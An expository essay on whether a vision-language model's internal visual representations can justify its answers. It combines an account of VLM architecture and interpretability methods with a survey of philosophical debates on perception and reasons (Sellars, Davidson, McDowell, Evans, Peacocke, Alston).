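# Whether internal visual representations ground a vision-language model's outputs

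## How a vision-language model answers from an image, and what grounding means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts, answer questions about documents and operate software from screenshots. The numbers a VLM computes between its input and its output are called activations. If the developer has published the model's weights, researchers can read the activations, copy them from one run to another and change them partway through a run. Epistemologists have long argued about what it takes for an experience to justify a belief rather than just produce it. We can similarly ask whether a VLM's non-verbal internal states ever support its output or only cause it.

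When a user gives a VLM a photograph of a banana recoloured blue and asks what colour the banana is, the model sometimes answers "blue" and sometimes "yellow". Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on pictures of this kind in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* and got both kinds of answer. The text alone makes "yellow" likely, whatever the image shows, and such an answer is usually called the language prior. "Blue" is correct, but a program that printed "blue" in reply to every question about colour would also be correct here, so something besides correctness must be true for "blue" to be an answer given for a reason.

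### From pixels to a word

Most current models combine a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) trace this template through several years of designs in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, and *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes it as typical.

The program begins by cutting the image into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The model in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) has an encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Its makers have usually trained it beforehand on images with captions, so that the vector for an image ends up near the vector for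 its own caption and far from those for other captions. Captions have therefore shaped what the encoder responds to, even though it outputs no words. Each patch vector belongs to one spot in the image, but *ConvCue* (2026) points out that it may also carry context from elsewhere. For example, a vector from the middle of the banana can carry information about the whole fruit.

These vectors do not fit the language model, which has its own space of vectors for words. The projector, usually a small network, maps them into that space, and the results are the image tokens. There can be fewer image tokens than patches, because some projectors merge neighbouring patches on the way. How little the projector needs to do is clear from Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They took GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision, kept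 it and a ready-made vision encoder fixed, and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters between them. Their description of the whole system fits on one line:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)]), where Z = P(E(x))

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the projector and f the language model. emb(q) is the list of vectors for the words of the question, and the semicolon joins two lists end to end. The language model takes in the image tokens "exactly as if they were token embeddings", that is, as if they were words. Some VLMs instead bring the image in through extra layers inside the language model, and Fuyu has no vision encoder and feeds in the image patches through a single linear step. Most experiments relevant to grounding concern the standard template.

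Inside the language model every position in the sequence, whether it holds an image token or a word, has a running vector. Each layer computes something and adds it to that vector, and the running sum goes by the name of the residual stream. Information moves between positions by attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

The layer compares each position's query vector with the key vectors. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of those vectors, keeps them in a manageable range. The mask M then adds 0 to the scores for the position itself and earlier ones, and minus infinity to the scores for later ones. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, with zero weight on later positions, and the position receives the weighted average of the value vectors V. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) explain in *What's in the Image?* that when the image comes first in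 the sequence, information can pass from the image to the question and from both to the answer, but never back to the image. So if no text precedes the image, the activations at the image tokens are the same whether the user then asks for the banana's colour or its price.

A visual state here means any activation in the vision encoder or at the image tokens that carries information from the image. The boundary is slightly artificial, because image information also reaches the token positions of the question. Kaduri and colleagues showed this in InternVL2-76B, with a check on the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked for descriptions of 80 photographs and blocked all attention from the generated words to the image tokens, so information about the picture could only come through the words "describe the image". The large model still named many of the right objects, with an F1 score of 0.4 against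 its own normal descriptions (1 would mean exactly the same objects). When they instead blocked attention from the question to the image, the score was zero. Some of that drop may come from running the network in a condition absent from its training, but the 0.4 is hard to explain unless the question's positions hold a summary of the scene.

The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an output matrix with one row for each word or word-piece in its vocabulary. This gives each word or word-piece a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks the most likely word or word-piece, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. "Verbal output" here means the resulting words, whether or not they amount to assertions.

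The text strongly influences those logits. Lee and colleagues measured this influence by running every test a second time without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions that come with pictures, GLM-5.2 got 56.8% right with the picture and 42.3% without it, where guessing would give about 12%. On one task, comparing how much light two surfaces reflect, the score was 14 points lower with the image than without it. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes a related result in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, in which researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by giving a chessboard the wrong number of rows. Five models, then among the best available, counted correctly only about 17.5% of the time and mostly gave the usual number instead. Telling them to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two points.

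### Four ways of looking inside

Suppose the model answers "blue" when shown the blue banana. The steps above are compatible with many explanations of that answer, and researchers have four main tools for choosing between them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation vector h and computes a score w·h + b. The researcher collects activations from many pictures with known colours and fits w and b so that the score separates blue from yellow. If the probe then works on new pictures, this shows only that h contains information about colour in a form that a linear classifier can extract. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that such decoding is only correlational, since a network may carry information that does not affect its output. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the colour, such as a trace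 left by the recolouring.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at some middle layer, applies the model's own output step to it, and returns the scores the words would get if the calculation stopped there. For a word t at layer ℓ,

logit(t) = LN(h) · W[t]

where h is the activation at that layer, LN is the model's final normalisation and W[t] is the row for t in the output matrix. Here is a toy case in which every number is made up. The vocabulary has three words, vectors have two entries, and normalisation does nothing. The rows are (2, 0) for "blue", (0, 2) for "yellow" and (0.5, 0.5) for "fruit".

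| Layer | h | "blue" | "yellow" | "fruit" | Probability of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 20 | (1.5, 1.0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 65% |
| last | (2.0, 0.5) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 90% |

At layer 10, the score for "blue" is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.0 = 1.0, which is lower than the score for "yellow". By layer 20, "blue" scores higher. This change may not mean that the model relied first on the prior and later on the image.

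That may be right, but the logit lens assumes that a middle layer already uses the same coordinates as the last one. In a different toy model, the layers after layer 10 might only swap the two entries of h. The state (0.5, 1.0) would then become (1.0, 0.5), and "blue" would win by 2 to 1, but the logit lens at layer 10 would still give "yellow". A Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how each final logit changes with small changes in h, which amounts to carrying the row for each word backwards through the remaining layers. Carried back through the swap, the row for "blue" becomes (0, 2), so its score at layer 10 is 2, the same as its final logit.

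Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens to GLM-5.2's image tokens for a photograph of a dog on grass. In the early layers, the top word was "grass" at nearly every patch, and "dog" began to replace it at the dog's patches only around the middle layers. With a Jacobian lens, the top word at the dog's patches was "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while the grass patches still gave "grass". A linear probe on the projector's output, before any language-model layers, already distinguished object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96 (the chance that it ranks a random object patch above a random background patch). The language model's layers added at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues conclude that the image tokens already carry the concepts when they enter the language model, which only translates them. This goes a bit further than the probe result supports, since object versus background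 is a much coarser distinction than dog versus cat, and the Jacobian lens is also an approximation. Still, a word's absence from a logit-lens reading is weak evidence that the corresponding information is missing from the hidden state.

In activation patching, the researcher intervenes on the model's activations. They run the model on a yellow banana and save the activations at some layer, then run it on the blue banana and overwrite that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the output changes from "blue" to "yellow", something in the overwritten activations affected the answer. This is causal evidence, which probes and lenses don't provide. But the patch replaces whatever differed between the two pictures, not just colour, so the researcher learns which layer mattered and much less about what information in it mattered. If the output doesn't change, the information may have reached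 it by another path.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations and leaves the rest of their content unchanged. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, for example, average the activations over many recoloured pictures, subtract the average over the matching normal ones, and add a multiple α of the difference d, so that an activation h becomes h + α·d. When the direction represents a concept, researchers also call this concept injection. Successful steering shows that adding the direction is enough to change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction when it isn't steered. A large α may also produce activations that no picture would.

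All of these tools need access to the activations, so nearly all the findings from them concern open-weight models. Trott is rightly cautious about applying those findings to the closed models that most people use.

### What "ground" means

Researchers often say that they want a VLM's answers to be grounded, and they mean several things by it.

The oldest sense of "grounding" in the field concerns the meaning of words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to. Harnad thought a computer that manipulates symbols by their shapes was in the same position, and that any meaning its symbols had came from the people who read them. He proposed tying the elementary symbols to non-symbolic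 representations that come from the senses. A VLM seems to fit this proposal, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer. They distinguish five uses of "grounding" in this debate. One of them, epistemic grounding, has a name that could mislead here. It means a link between words and a store of information, as when the medical program MYCIN looked up its rules about blood infections, and the link alone does not establish whether the stored information gives anyone a good reason to accept a diagnosis.

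Engineers use "visual grounding" in a more practical sense, which Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit define as the ability to locate the objects or regions in an image that a text describes. A model might do this by printing the corner coordinates of a box around the banana. It could draw that box perfectly and still answer "yellow". Their survey reports that training on such tasks has not turned out to reduce hallucinated objects. This is what one would expect if locating an object and answering from it are separate skills.

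Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count an answer as grounded when it follows the image rather than the prior. This is closer to the sense at issue here, but it concerns which answer the model gave. The sense that matters for justification is older and applies to claims. A ground, or reason, for the claim that the banana is blue is something that counts in favour of its being true.

### Causes and reasons

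Many causes of belief are not reasons for it. If a knock on the head convinces a man that it is raining, the knock explains his belief but does not support it. If he believes it because he hears drops on the roof, the sound both explains and supports his belief. In the ordinary good case, a reason for a belief is also a cause of it.

Every verbal output of a VLM has causes, and patching can find them, but a cause of an answer may not support it. Suppose every training photograph with the answer "blue" had a small watermark in the corner, and the trained model is asked the colour of a banana in a new photograph with the same watermark. Patching might well find that activations at the corner patches drive the output "blue", and that finding would be as solid as any other patching result. Yet the corner of the photograph has no bearing on the banana's colour. The watermark was excellent evidence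 of blue things only within the training set. Whether a state supports a claim therefore depends partly on how states of that kind correlate with facts about the world, which the causal diagram of a single run doesn't show.

Millière and Buckner warn that language models can be "right for the wrong reasons", for example when test questions have leaked into the training data or when a shallow regularity happens to pick out the correct answer. "Reasons" here mostly means the causes of an answer, but the underlying worry is about whether those causes support it.

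Philosophers also distinguish propositional justification, which is having good support for a belief, from doxastic justification, which requires holding the belief because of that support. A juror who has heard conclusive testimony against the defendant, but votes to convict because she dislikes his face, has propositional justification for her verdict but lacks doxastic justification. Philosophers call the missing relation, between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it, basing.

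This vocabulary was developed for people, who have beliefs, and it is disputed whether a VLM has any. But the distinction can also be applied to answers, since a VLM may have a visual state that supports "blue" while its output comes from somewhere else. An ordinary banana hides this because the picture and the text both favour "yellow", so the output "yellow" doesn't reveal which of them produced it. A blue banana is more useful because the picture favours "blue" while the text still favours "yellow". If the model answers "yellow" although some visual state supports "blue", it does worse than the juror, who at least reached the verdict that the evidence favoured.

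### Justified for the model, or for the user

A user can have good reason to believe a VLM's answer even when the model has no reason for it, just as someone who reads a thermometer is justified in believing that it is 20 degrees outside although the thermometer itself isn't justified in anything. The user's justification is easily confused with the model's because people say "the answer is justified" in both cases.

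An output's usefulness to the user depends largely on how well the model's outputs match the facts. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a model outputs "yellow" for 99 of 100 yellow bananas and 40 of 100 blue ones, and "blue" for the rest. Then "yellow" is about two and a half times as likely from a yellow banana as from a blue one, while "blue" is sixty times as likely from a blue banana as from a yellow one. A user who knows these rates learns much more from "blue" than from "yellow", and doesn't need to know what happens at layer 20. If the model output "yellow" for every banana, the user would learn nothing about the picture from the answer, even when it was correct.

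The model's answer can also rest on a faultless visual state when the user isn't justified in believing it. For example, the user might have just heard, wrongly, that the vision encoder is faulty. This news is a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the support a reason gives. It removes the user's justification but doesn't change the model's state.

Whether a visual state can justify an answer for the model itself is the harder question. Theories of justification suggest several conditions for it, though few philosophers would insist on all of them:

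- The state must be the kind of thing that can be a reason, even if it contains no words and perhaps no concepts.
- It must represent the banana as blue, which takes more than varying with the colour of the pixels.
- The answer must be based on that state, and not on the language prior or on some irrelevant feature of the picture.
- According to some views, the model must already have turned the state into something like the word or concept "blue" before it can support a sentence.
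- The route from image to answer must tend to produce true answers, as reliabilism requires.
- The state must be open to the model in such a way that the model could tell what its answer rests on, which is the demand of access internalism.

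## Whether a state without words or concepts can be a reason

Philosophers debated whether a wordless state can be a reason long before VLMs existed, and they had human sensations in mind. For example, a woman choosing paint might hold two red chips against her kitchen wall. She can see that the chips differ slightly, but she has no word for either shade and couldn't pick either out tomorrow. She comes to believe that only the left chip matches the wall, and if someone asks her why, she will say that she can see it. Most people would accept this as a reason, but several philosophers would reject it or accept it only under conditions that she may not meet.

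### Sellars and the myth of the given

Many theories of knowledge hold that everything we know about the world rests on what we receive directly through the senses, which supports our other beliefs and needs no support itself. Wilfrid Sellars called this idea the myth of the given in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lectures he gave in London in 1956. The argument philosophers usually take from him is a dilemma about propositional content. A state has propositional content if it represents that something is so, for example that the chip is red.

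1. A sensory state either has propositional content or lacks it.
2. If it lacks such content, it cannot support a belief, because it contains nothing from which the belief could follow.
3. If it has such content, it is already a case of taking something to be so, and it needs support itself.
4. A foundation would have to support beliefs without needing support.
5. So nothing simply given to the senses can be a foundation.

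Sellars sets the argument out differently, beginning with sense-datum theories, which hold that we directly sense private items such as a patch of red. He observes that we know facts (that the patch is red), whereas the patch is a thing, and sensing a thing isn't yet knowing anything about it. So a sense-datum theorist must either accept that sensing isn't knowledge or say that we sense facts rather than things.

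He then sharpens the difficulty into three claims that cannot all be true:

- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- The ability to sense is unlearned.
- The ability to know that something is so is learned.

If sensing were unlearned and brought knowledge with it, a newborn baby would know that a patch is red without having learned anything. A theorist could deny that sensing brings knowledge, but then sensing is at most a precondition of knowledge. She could say that we learn to sense, but this would make sense data unlike ordinary sensations such as itches and tickles, which we don't learn to have. Or she could accept that the baby knows the patch is red, but most empiricists thought that classifying things takes learning. Sellars accepts that we have sensations, even as newborns, but denies that having a sensation is knowing something.

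When Sellars says that an experience with propositional content needs support, he means that it depends on the perceiver's concepts and other knowledge. The woman sees that the chip is red without inferring it from anything else. But she couldn't see this without the concept of red, which she acquired over a long time from other speakers, or without knowing a good deal about how colours look in different lights. Sellars also thinks she must know that her own colour reports are reliable. Observation supports other beliefs but also depends on them in a different way. So on his view perception can justify beliefs, but no sensory episode has authority regardless of what else the perceiver knows.

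His account has more trouble with the unnamed shade. Sellars holds that all awareness of sorts and resemblances depends on language. The woman has the words "red" and "matches", so she can see that the left chip matches the wall, and her sensations help cause her to see this. But she has no word for the shade, so on his view it isn't among her reasons. Yet the shade determined her choice, since she would have rejected the left chip if it had been very slightly more orange.

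### Davidson's claim that only beliefs are reasons

Donald Davidson put the restriction more bluntly in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983): "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief" (quoted in Ginsborg 2006, *Reasons for Belief*). A sensation can cause a belief, and awareness of the sensation can justify one, but Davidson thought this awareness was itself a belief. He would therefore say that the woman's reason is something like her belief that the left chip looks the same as the wall. Seeing the chip would explain how she came to have that belief but would not support it.

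Davidson argues that sensations can't have a logical relation to beliefs, because they aren't beliefs or other propositional attitudes (states such as believing or hoping that something is so). In his view, the relation must therefore be causal, and a causal explanation of a belief doesn't show why the belief is justified.

Howard-Snyder argues in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea* that Davidson's claim about causes can be read in two ways, and that his argument fails on both. If Davidson meant that causation is the only relation between an experience and a belief, he was wrong, since there are many others. If he meant that causation is one of several relations, the claim leaves open whether one of the others justifies the belief. Philosophers who think experience can justify a belief have always required more than causation, for instance that the experience makes the belief likely to be true,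 or that the believer has no good reason to distrust it.

A better argument can be built from what Davidson wrote elsewhere about confirmation. Whatever justifies a belief must confirm it, that is, make it more likely to be true. Only a propositional attitude can confirm anything, and an experience isn't one. Howard-Snyder denies that only propositional attitudes can confirm. When his wife pinches him, the pain makes it extremely likely that his belief that he is in pain is true. When a wall looks smooth to him, its looking smooth makes it much more likely than not that it is smooth. In both cases, he insists, the state itself raises the probability, and not just the truth of some proposition about the state. (He adds that if being justified is only a matter of having violated no duty as a thinker, a justified belief needn't be confirmed at all. The victim of a deceiving demon may have done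 everything right.)

The wall is a good example, but the pain is a poor one, because there the belief is about the experience itself. Even with the wall, the reply doesn't show that an experience can be a reason for a belief. Dark clouds make rain likely, but they aren't anyone's reason for expecting rain until that person notices them. Davidson could likewise agree that an experience raises the probability of a belief and still deny that it is the believer's reason.

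Ginsborg distinguishes two senses of "reason". If someone believes that the food in her freezer will melt because the door is open, her reason in the first sense is the fact that the door is open. She would cite this fact herself, and if the door is shut, she has no such reason. In the second sense, her reason is her belief that the door is open, which makes it reasonable for her to expect the food to melt even if the door is shut. Davidson was talking about reasons in this second sense, which we look for when we ask whether someone else's belief is rational.

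According to Ginsborg, a psychological state is a reason in Davidson's sense only if being in it involves treating some fact as a reason. She imagines a woman who sees a doctor because she believes she is overweight. The doctor finds high cholesterol and tells her to exercise. Her belief about her weight has led her to believe she needs to exercise, and the two beliefs are connected in content, since overweight people usually do need exercise. But the belief about her weight may not be her reason, because she may be relying entirely on the cholesterol finding. So a causal link and suitable content together are not enough to make a state a reason in Davidson's sense. Ginsborg concludes that an experience that isn't a belief can be a reason in some sense, but not in Davidson's.

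### McDowell: experience with concepts already in it

John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), agrees with Davidson that a bare sensation can't be a reason, but he doesn't think experience is bare sensation. When the woman sees that the chip is red, her seeing already involves the concept of red, before she has judged anything. McDowell therefore replaces Davidson's principle with a weaker one, that a reason for a belief must lie within "the space of concepts" (quoted in Ginsborg) but need not be a belief. An experience and a belief can then have the same content, as when the woman sees that the chip is red and, trusting her eyes, believes that it is red.

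He supports this with an everyday example. If someone is asked why she believes that an object in front of her is square, she may well answer that it looks square. We take this as a justification, not an excuse. If her experience had only caused her belief, we could say that she wasn't to blame for believing it, but not that she had a reason to.

McDowell's main worry is that if experience never gave us reasons, our beliefs wouldn't be about the world at all. They would be "frictionless spinning in a void", a phrase Ginsborg quotes. So McDowell thinks Davidson isn't entitled even to the idea of a body of beliefs, justified or not.

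McDowell can resist the dilemma by denying that every state with propositional content needs support of its own. The woman takes in that the chip looks red without deciding or concluding that it does, and she commits herself only when she judges. Her experience still depends on concepts she has learned along with much else, so it isn't given in the sense Sellars attacked.

But a person can have an experience with conceptual content and give it no credence. Two lines of equal length can look unequal to someone who knows the trick. It appears to her that one is longer, and her experience involves all the concepts needed to think so, but she doesn't treat it as a fact to reason from. If Ginsborg is right that a reason in Davidson's sense has to involve treating something as a fact that counts in favour, conceptual content isn't enough. It lacks something like acceptance, which belief adds. McDowell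 can reply that the experience offers a reason, which her other knowledge defeats. That seems a fair description of the illusion, but it describes a reason available to her, and Ginsborg is asking what makes such a reason her own.

McDowell changed his account in a later essay, "Avoiding the Myth of the Given". As Thaning explains in *McDowell's New Conceptualism*, he no longer takes the content of experience to be propositional, at least when the experience is of an object. He now calls it intuitional, using "intuition" in Kant's sense of having an object in view. He also now allows a judgement to go beyond the experience that grounds it. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a cardinal and knows at once, without inference, what it is. McDowell used to hold that the concept of a cardinal must then be part of the content of her experience. He now thinks her experience may just present the bird, with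 its shape, colour and position, and that she recognises it as a cardinal by applying a further ability to what she sees anyway.

McDowell holds that the content of perception is still conceptual, because every aspect of it is in a form that the perceiver could pick out and use in a judgement, even if she never does. He also restates the Myth of the Given as the mistake of supposing that our senses, which we share with animals that don't reason, could make things available to rational thought without our capacity for reason.

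*Mind and World* neatly explained how experience justifies belief by saying that the two have the same content. The new account gives up this explanation, since an experience that contains no proposition can't contain the one the woman believes. This is a real disadvantage, and *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) argues that McDowell should have kept his original view. Also, if an experience without propositional content can justify a belief, then not all justification consists in logical relations between propositions. The assumption that it does was the main reason for thinking that a state without concepts couldn't justify anything. McDowell would answer that the involvement of concepts was always the important part, but he then has to explain why concepts are needed without appealing to such relations.

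### Content that does not need concepts

Gareth Evans, whose 1982 work brought the term "nonconceptual content" into current debate, held that what the senses deliver has content of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) defines a state as having such content if it can represent the world even though whoever is in the state lacks the concepts needed to say how. A belief, by contrast, has to be described in the terms in which the believer thinks. It would be wrong to describe a man's belief that his car is in the driveway in terms of particle physics, because he doesn't think of his car that way. Evans and his successors say that this restriction doesn't apply to perceptions.

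Christopher Peacocke proposed that an experience represents a way of filling the space around the perceiver, with surfaces of certain colours at certain distances and in certain directions. The experience is correct if the real space is filled that way and incorrect if it isn't, so it can be right or wrong without anyone having put it into concepts. It can also be exact in ways that thought is not. Someone who sees how far away a door is sees a definite distance, but doesn't see it in metres or feet.

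The woman with the paint chips is the standard example in favour of this view. She can tell her two shades, red27 and red29, apart, but she has only the concept of red and would correctly judge both chips to be red. Evans doubted that people have a colour concept for every shade they can discriminate. If they don't, the woman's experience represents detail that her concepts can't express, and that detail is nonconceptual. Philosophers call this the argument from fineness of grain.

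McDowell replies that she does have a concept for the shade. She can look at the chip and think "that shade" or "coloured thus". Such demonstrative concepts get their precision from the sample in front of her, so she can have one for every shade she can see. When she then says that the chip is red, she moves from a more specific concept to a less specific one.

Critics have raised several objections to this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in detail. One concerns memory. A concept can be used again, so a person who has a concept of red27 should be able to recognise red27 when she next sees it. Sean Kelly calls this the re-identification condition. People can see finer differences between shades than they can remember, so the woman can see red27 clearly and fail the condition a moment later. The objection is awkward for McDowell because he described the ability behind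 "that shade" as a capacity for recognition. Bill Brewer responds by revising the condition, and Philippe Chuard has argued that no version of it is necessary for having a demonstrative concept.

Richard Heck raised a more troublesome objection, about the order of explanation. The woman can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. If her seeing explains her concept, the concept can't be what gives her seeing its content. Brewer answers that seeing the shade consists partly in having a content in which "that shade" figures, rather than causing her to have the concept. This removes the circle, but if seeing a shade is enough for having the concept, a pigeon that can tell red27 from red29 would seem to have it too, unless Brewer denies that the pigeon sees the shade as we do. "Concept" would then mean little more than the ability to discriminate, while McDowell needed it to mean a capacity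 that belongs to reason.

In Heck's second case, someone hallucinates a shade that has never existed anywhere. "That shade" has no sample to pick out, yet the experience seems as specific as any other. Kelly's example is a wall half in sunlight. We see the two halves as having the same colour, but they don't look the same. "That colour" picks out one colour in both, so it doesn't capture the difference. Peacocke, though he opposes McDowell's view, thinks that concepts for the lighting could account for it.

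Even if "that shade" gives the woman a concept for everything she sees, this doesn't show that she needs the concept in order to see it, so McDowell's position would still lack positive support. The fineness-of-grain argument also has a gap, as Heck himself pointed out. It shows only that she can be in a perceptual state without having certain concepts, which doesn't establish that the state has a different kind of content from a belief. José Luis Bermúdez thinks we can still draw that conclusion, because it's hard to explain why belief would require concepts and perception wouldn't unless their contents differed.

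Another argument starts from a point Sellars himself insisted on, that people acquire their colour concepts. They apparently do so partly by seeing colours. If a child needed the concept of red to see red things as red, seeing them that way couldn't help explain how she acquired the concept. Sellars anticipated this argument and replied that the child's sensations can help cause her to learn the concept without being any kind of awareness of redness. Whether that reply is enough depends on one's view of infants and animals. If a baby and a dog see a brown tree in green grass much as an adult does, it's odd to deny that they represent it at all because they lack the words. Peacocke came to regard this as the most important consideration in favour of his view.

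McDowell could grant that nonconceptual content exists and still maintain that it only causes beliefs and isn't a reason for them. Heck answers that a content can be consistent with a belief, or make it more probable, without being made of concepts. Peacocke argues that having the concept of a square partly consists in being disposed to apply it when things look square in the nonconceptual way. Someone who does so isn't just reacting to a cause, because the link between the look and the judgement is part of the concept she is using. She can also ask herself whether the way things look is a reason to judge as she does.

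Brewer doubts that this is enough for her to appreciate the experience as a reason. Peacocke's account also fits squares better than it fits red27, because the woman has no lasting concept of that shade for the experience to be tied to. The account can still explain her belief about the wall. That belief involves the concept of matching, and having this concept plausibly includes applying it when two colours look exactly alike.

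### Objects that look a certain way

Alston (2002), in *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"*, defends a kind of givenness that does not require nonconceptual content in Peacocke's sense. He concedes that nobody has nonconceptual knowledge that something is so, but he thinks people do have a direct awareness of things, which consists in the things looking some way to them. If you think about your front yard with your eyes shut, wondering whether there are any squirrels in it, and then open your eyes, the trees are now present to you, whereas before you were only entertaining propositions about them. A fruit can look to someone the way mangoes look even if she has never heard of a mango and so can't take it to be one.

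Sellars's account of looks would rule this out. He suggests that when we report that a tie looks green to Jones, we attribute to Jones's experience the claim that the tie is green, without endorsing that claim ourselves. If so, a look is a claim, and claims require concepts. One argument for this account is that nobody can have the concept of looking green without the concept of being green. Alston accepts that the two concepts may be connected in this way, but points out that it doesn't follow that looks themselves involve concepts. Having the concept of a digestive tract likewise requires having the concept of digestion, but digestive tracts don't use concepts.

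The two accounts disagree about the paint chip. Sellars counts it as a merit of his account that a thing can look red without looking any particular shade of red, since a claim can be unspecific. For Alston, every look is fully specific. The chip looks red27 to the woman even if she doesn't notice the exact shade or can't put it into concepts, and only her report is unspecific. Alston seems to be right, because when she holds the chip to the wall, she uses exactly the detail that her report leaves out.

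Alston holds that things are generally the way they look, so if something looks like a computer to him, he is justified in believing it to be one unless he has reason to think otherwise. Davidson argues that sensations merely cause beliefs, but Alston answers that some causes also justify the beliefs they produce. Paranoia doesn't, but a thing's looking like a rabbit does justify the belief that it is one. In his view, the look justifies the belief only because it also causes it. He suspects that his opponents confuse being justified in a belief with justifying it to somebody, which requires an argument made up of propositions. People are justified in many beliefs that they have never argued for and couldn't.

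This convincingly answers Davidson's argument, but as a positive case it depends heavily on the principle that things are generally as they look. Alston says the principle commends itself to reason. Sellars could accept it and add that the woman benefits from it only because she herself knows something like it.

Martinis (2024), in *Perceptual justification and objectual attitudes*, takes up the same issue but, unlike Alston, treats perception as representational. She starts from an argument she finds in McDowell and others. According to this argument, if perception justifies belief, the relation between them must be rational and not just causal. It can be rational only if logical relations hold between their contents, and logical relations hold only between propositions. So perception must have propositional content.

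She rejects the claim that a rational relation requires logical relations between contents. She argues that propositional content isn't sufficient for justification, since a woman's desire that there be a million euros in her bank account has propositional content but does nothing to justify the belief that the money is there. She argues that it isn't necessary either, because a pain can justify the belief that one is in pain, and it's doubtful that a pain has propositional content. The desire is a good example, but the pain has the same weakness as Howard-Snyder's pinch, because the belief is about the very state that is supposed to justify it.

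On the other side, Timothy Williamson gives the example of a lawyer who holds up a bloody knife in court and says nothing. The jury has no reason to convict until someone states what the knife shows. Martinis replies with a distinction from James Pryor. Justifying a belief can mean showing that it is reasonable, which requires premises. It can also mean making the belief reasonable, as light can make a room beautiful without proving that it is beautiful. An experience could make a belief reasonable without being a premise in anyone's argument.

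Martinis says that a perception without a proposition would represent an object, a property or a kind, more like the exclamation "Dog!" than the sentence "There is a dog". It would be accurate by degrees rather than true or false, like a portrait that gets the nose right and the chin slightly wrong. David Papineau thinks a picture is just a very dense description, equivalent to an enormous conjunction of propositions. Martinis answers that one could in principle arrange copies of a painting in a continuous series from the most to the least accurate, whereas copies scored pixel by pixel as right or wrong always differ by whole steps. This may not refute Papineau, since propositions about exact lengths and hues can also vary continuously. But her case doesn't depend on refuting him, because if pictures are dense propositions, perceptions can be too, and they would then meet the requirement.

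Martinis requires only that the experience of the woman with the chips represents this very colour and presents it as really there, as a desire or a daydream would not. The experience doesn't also have to represent that anything has the colour, and she doesn't need the concept "that shade". Martinis explains how the experience presents the colour as really there in terms of what the experience is like for the person who has it.

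### What follows for a visual state in a model

None of these arguments was made with VLMs in mind, so applying any of them to one is an extrapolation. Suppose a VLM has a visual state that represents a banana as a particular shade of blue, and the model's vocabulary has no word for that shade. Suppose also that the model's answer "blue" is based on this state, and that answers produced in this way are usually true. The remaining question is whether such a state can be a reason at all.

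Sellars would probably say that such a state can't be a reason. It would be one of the causes of the word "blue", as human sensations are causes of colour reports. He found it inadequate to say that "This is green" expresses knowledge whenever it is a trained response to green things, and he compared such a response to a thermometer's. But a vision encoder's visual states come from training, unlike a newborn baby's, and this matters to his argument. A defender of the model could therefore say that its "sensing" is learned. Saying the same of human sense data would break their link with sensations such as itches, but image tokens have no such link to preserve. This would make the three claims consistent, but it wouldn't give the state the authority that Sellars denied to sensations, because that authority comes from a wider body of knowledge and from taking part in the practice of giving reasons.

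On Davidson's principle, the state can be a reason only if it is a belief. If the model has no beliefs, it has no reasons for any of its outputs, including purely textual ones. If it believes that the banana looks blue, that belief could be its reason, and the visual state would only be the cause of the belief. Activations in an encoder aren't disqualified as reasons just because they are events. Davidson remarked that an experience is only an event in the world or in the sensory apparatus, but Howard-Snyder replied, about the human case, that beliefs are events in the world too.

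On McDowell's original view, the visual state would count as a reason only if conceptual capacities were at work in it, the same ones the subject uses to make and revise judgements. Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2's image tokens carry information about kinds of object, such as dogs and grass, but a state can distinguish dogs from grass without any such capacity being exercised. McDowell's later view would no longer require a grid of vectors to amount to a proposition, but it would still require that reason be involved, which for him was always the harder requirement.

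Philosophers who accept nonconceptual content are the most willing to count a state without words or concepts as a reason. On Heck's view, if the state can be correct or incorrect about the banana's colour, it can make "the banana is blue" more probable, even without a word for the shade. Peacocke would also ask whether the model has a concept of blue that is partly defined by states of this sort. Evans took perceptual information to be unconscious until it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. A VLM has a similar structure, with a vision encoder that feeds a language model, though it is an open question whether the language model thinks in Evans's sense. In 1990, Adrian Cussins had already proposed that nonconceptual content fits naturally with neural-network models of the mind.

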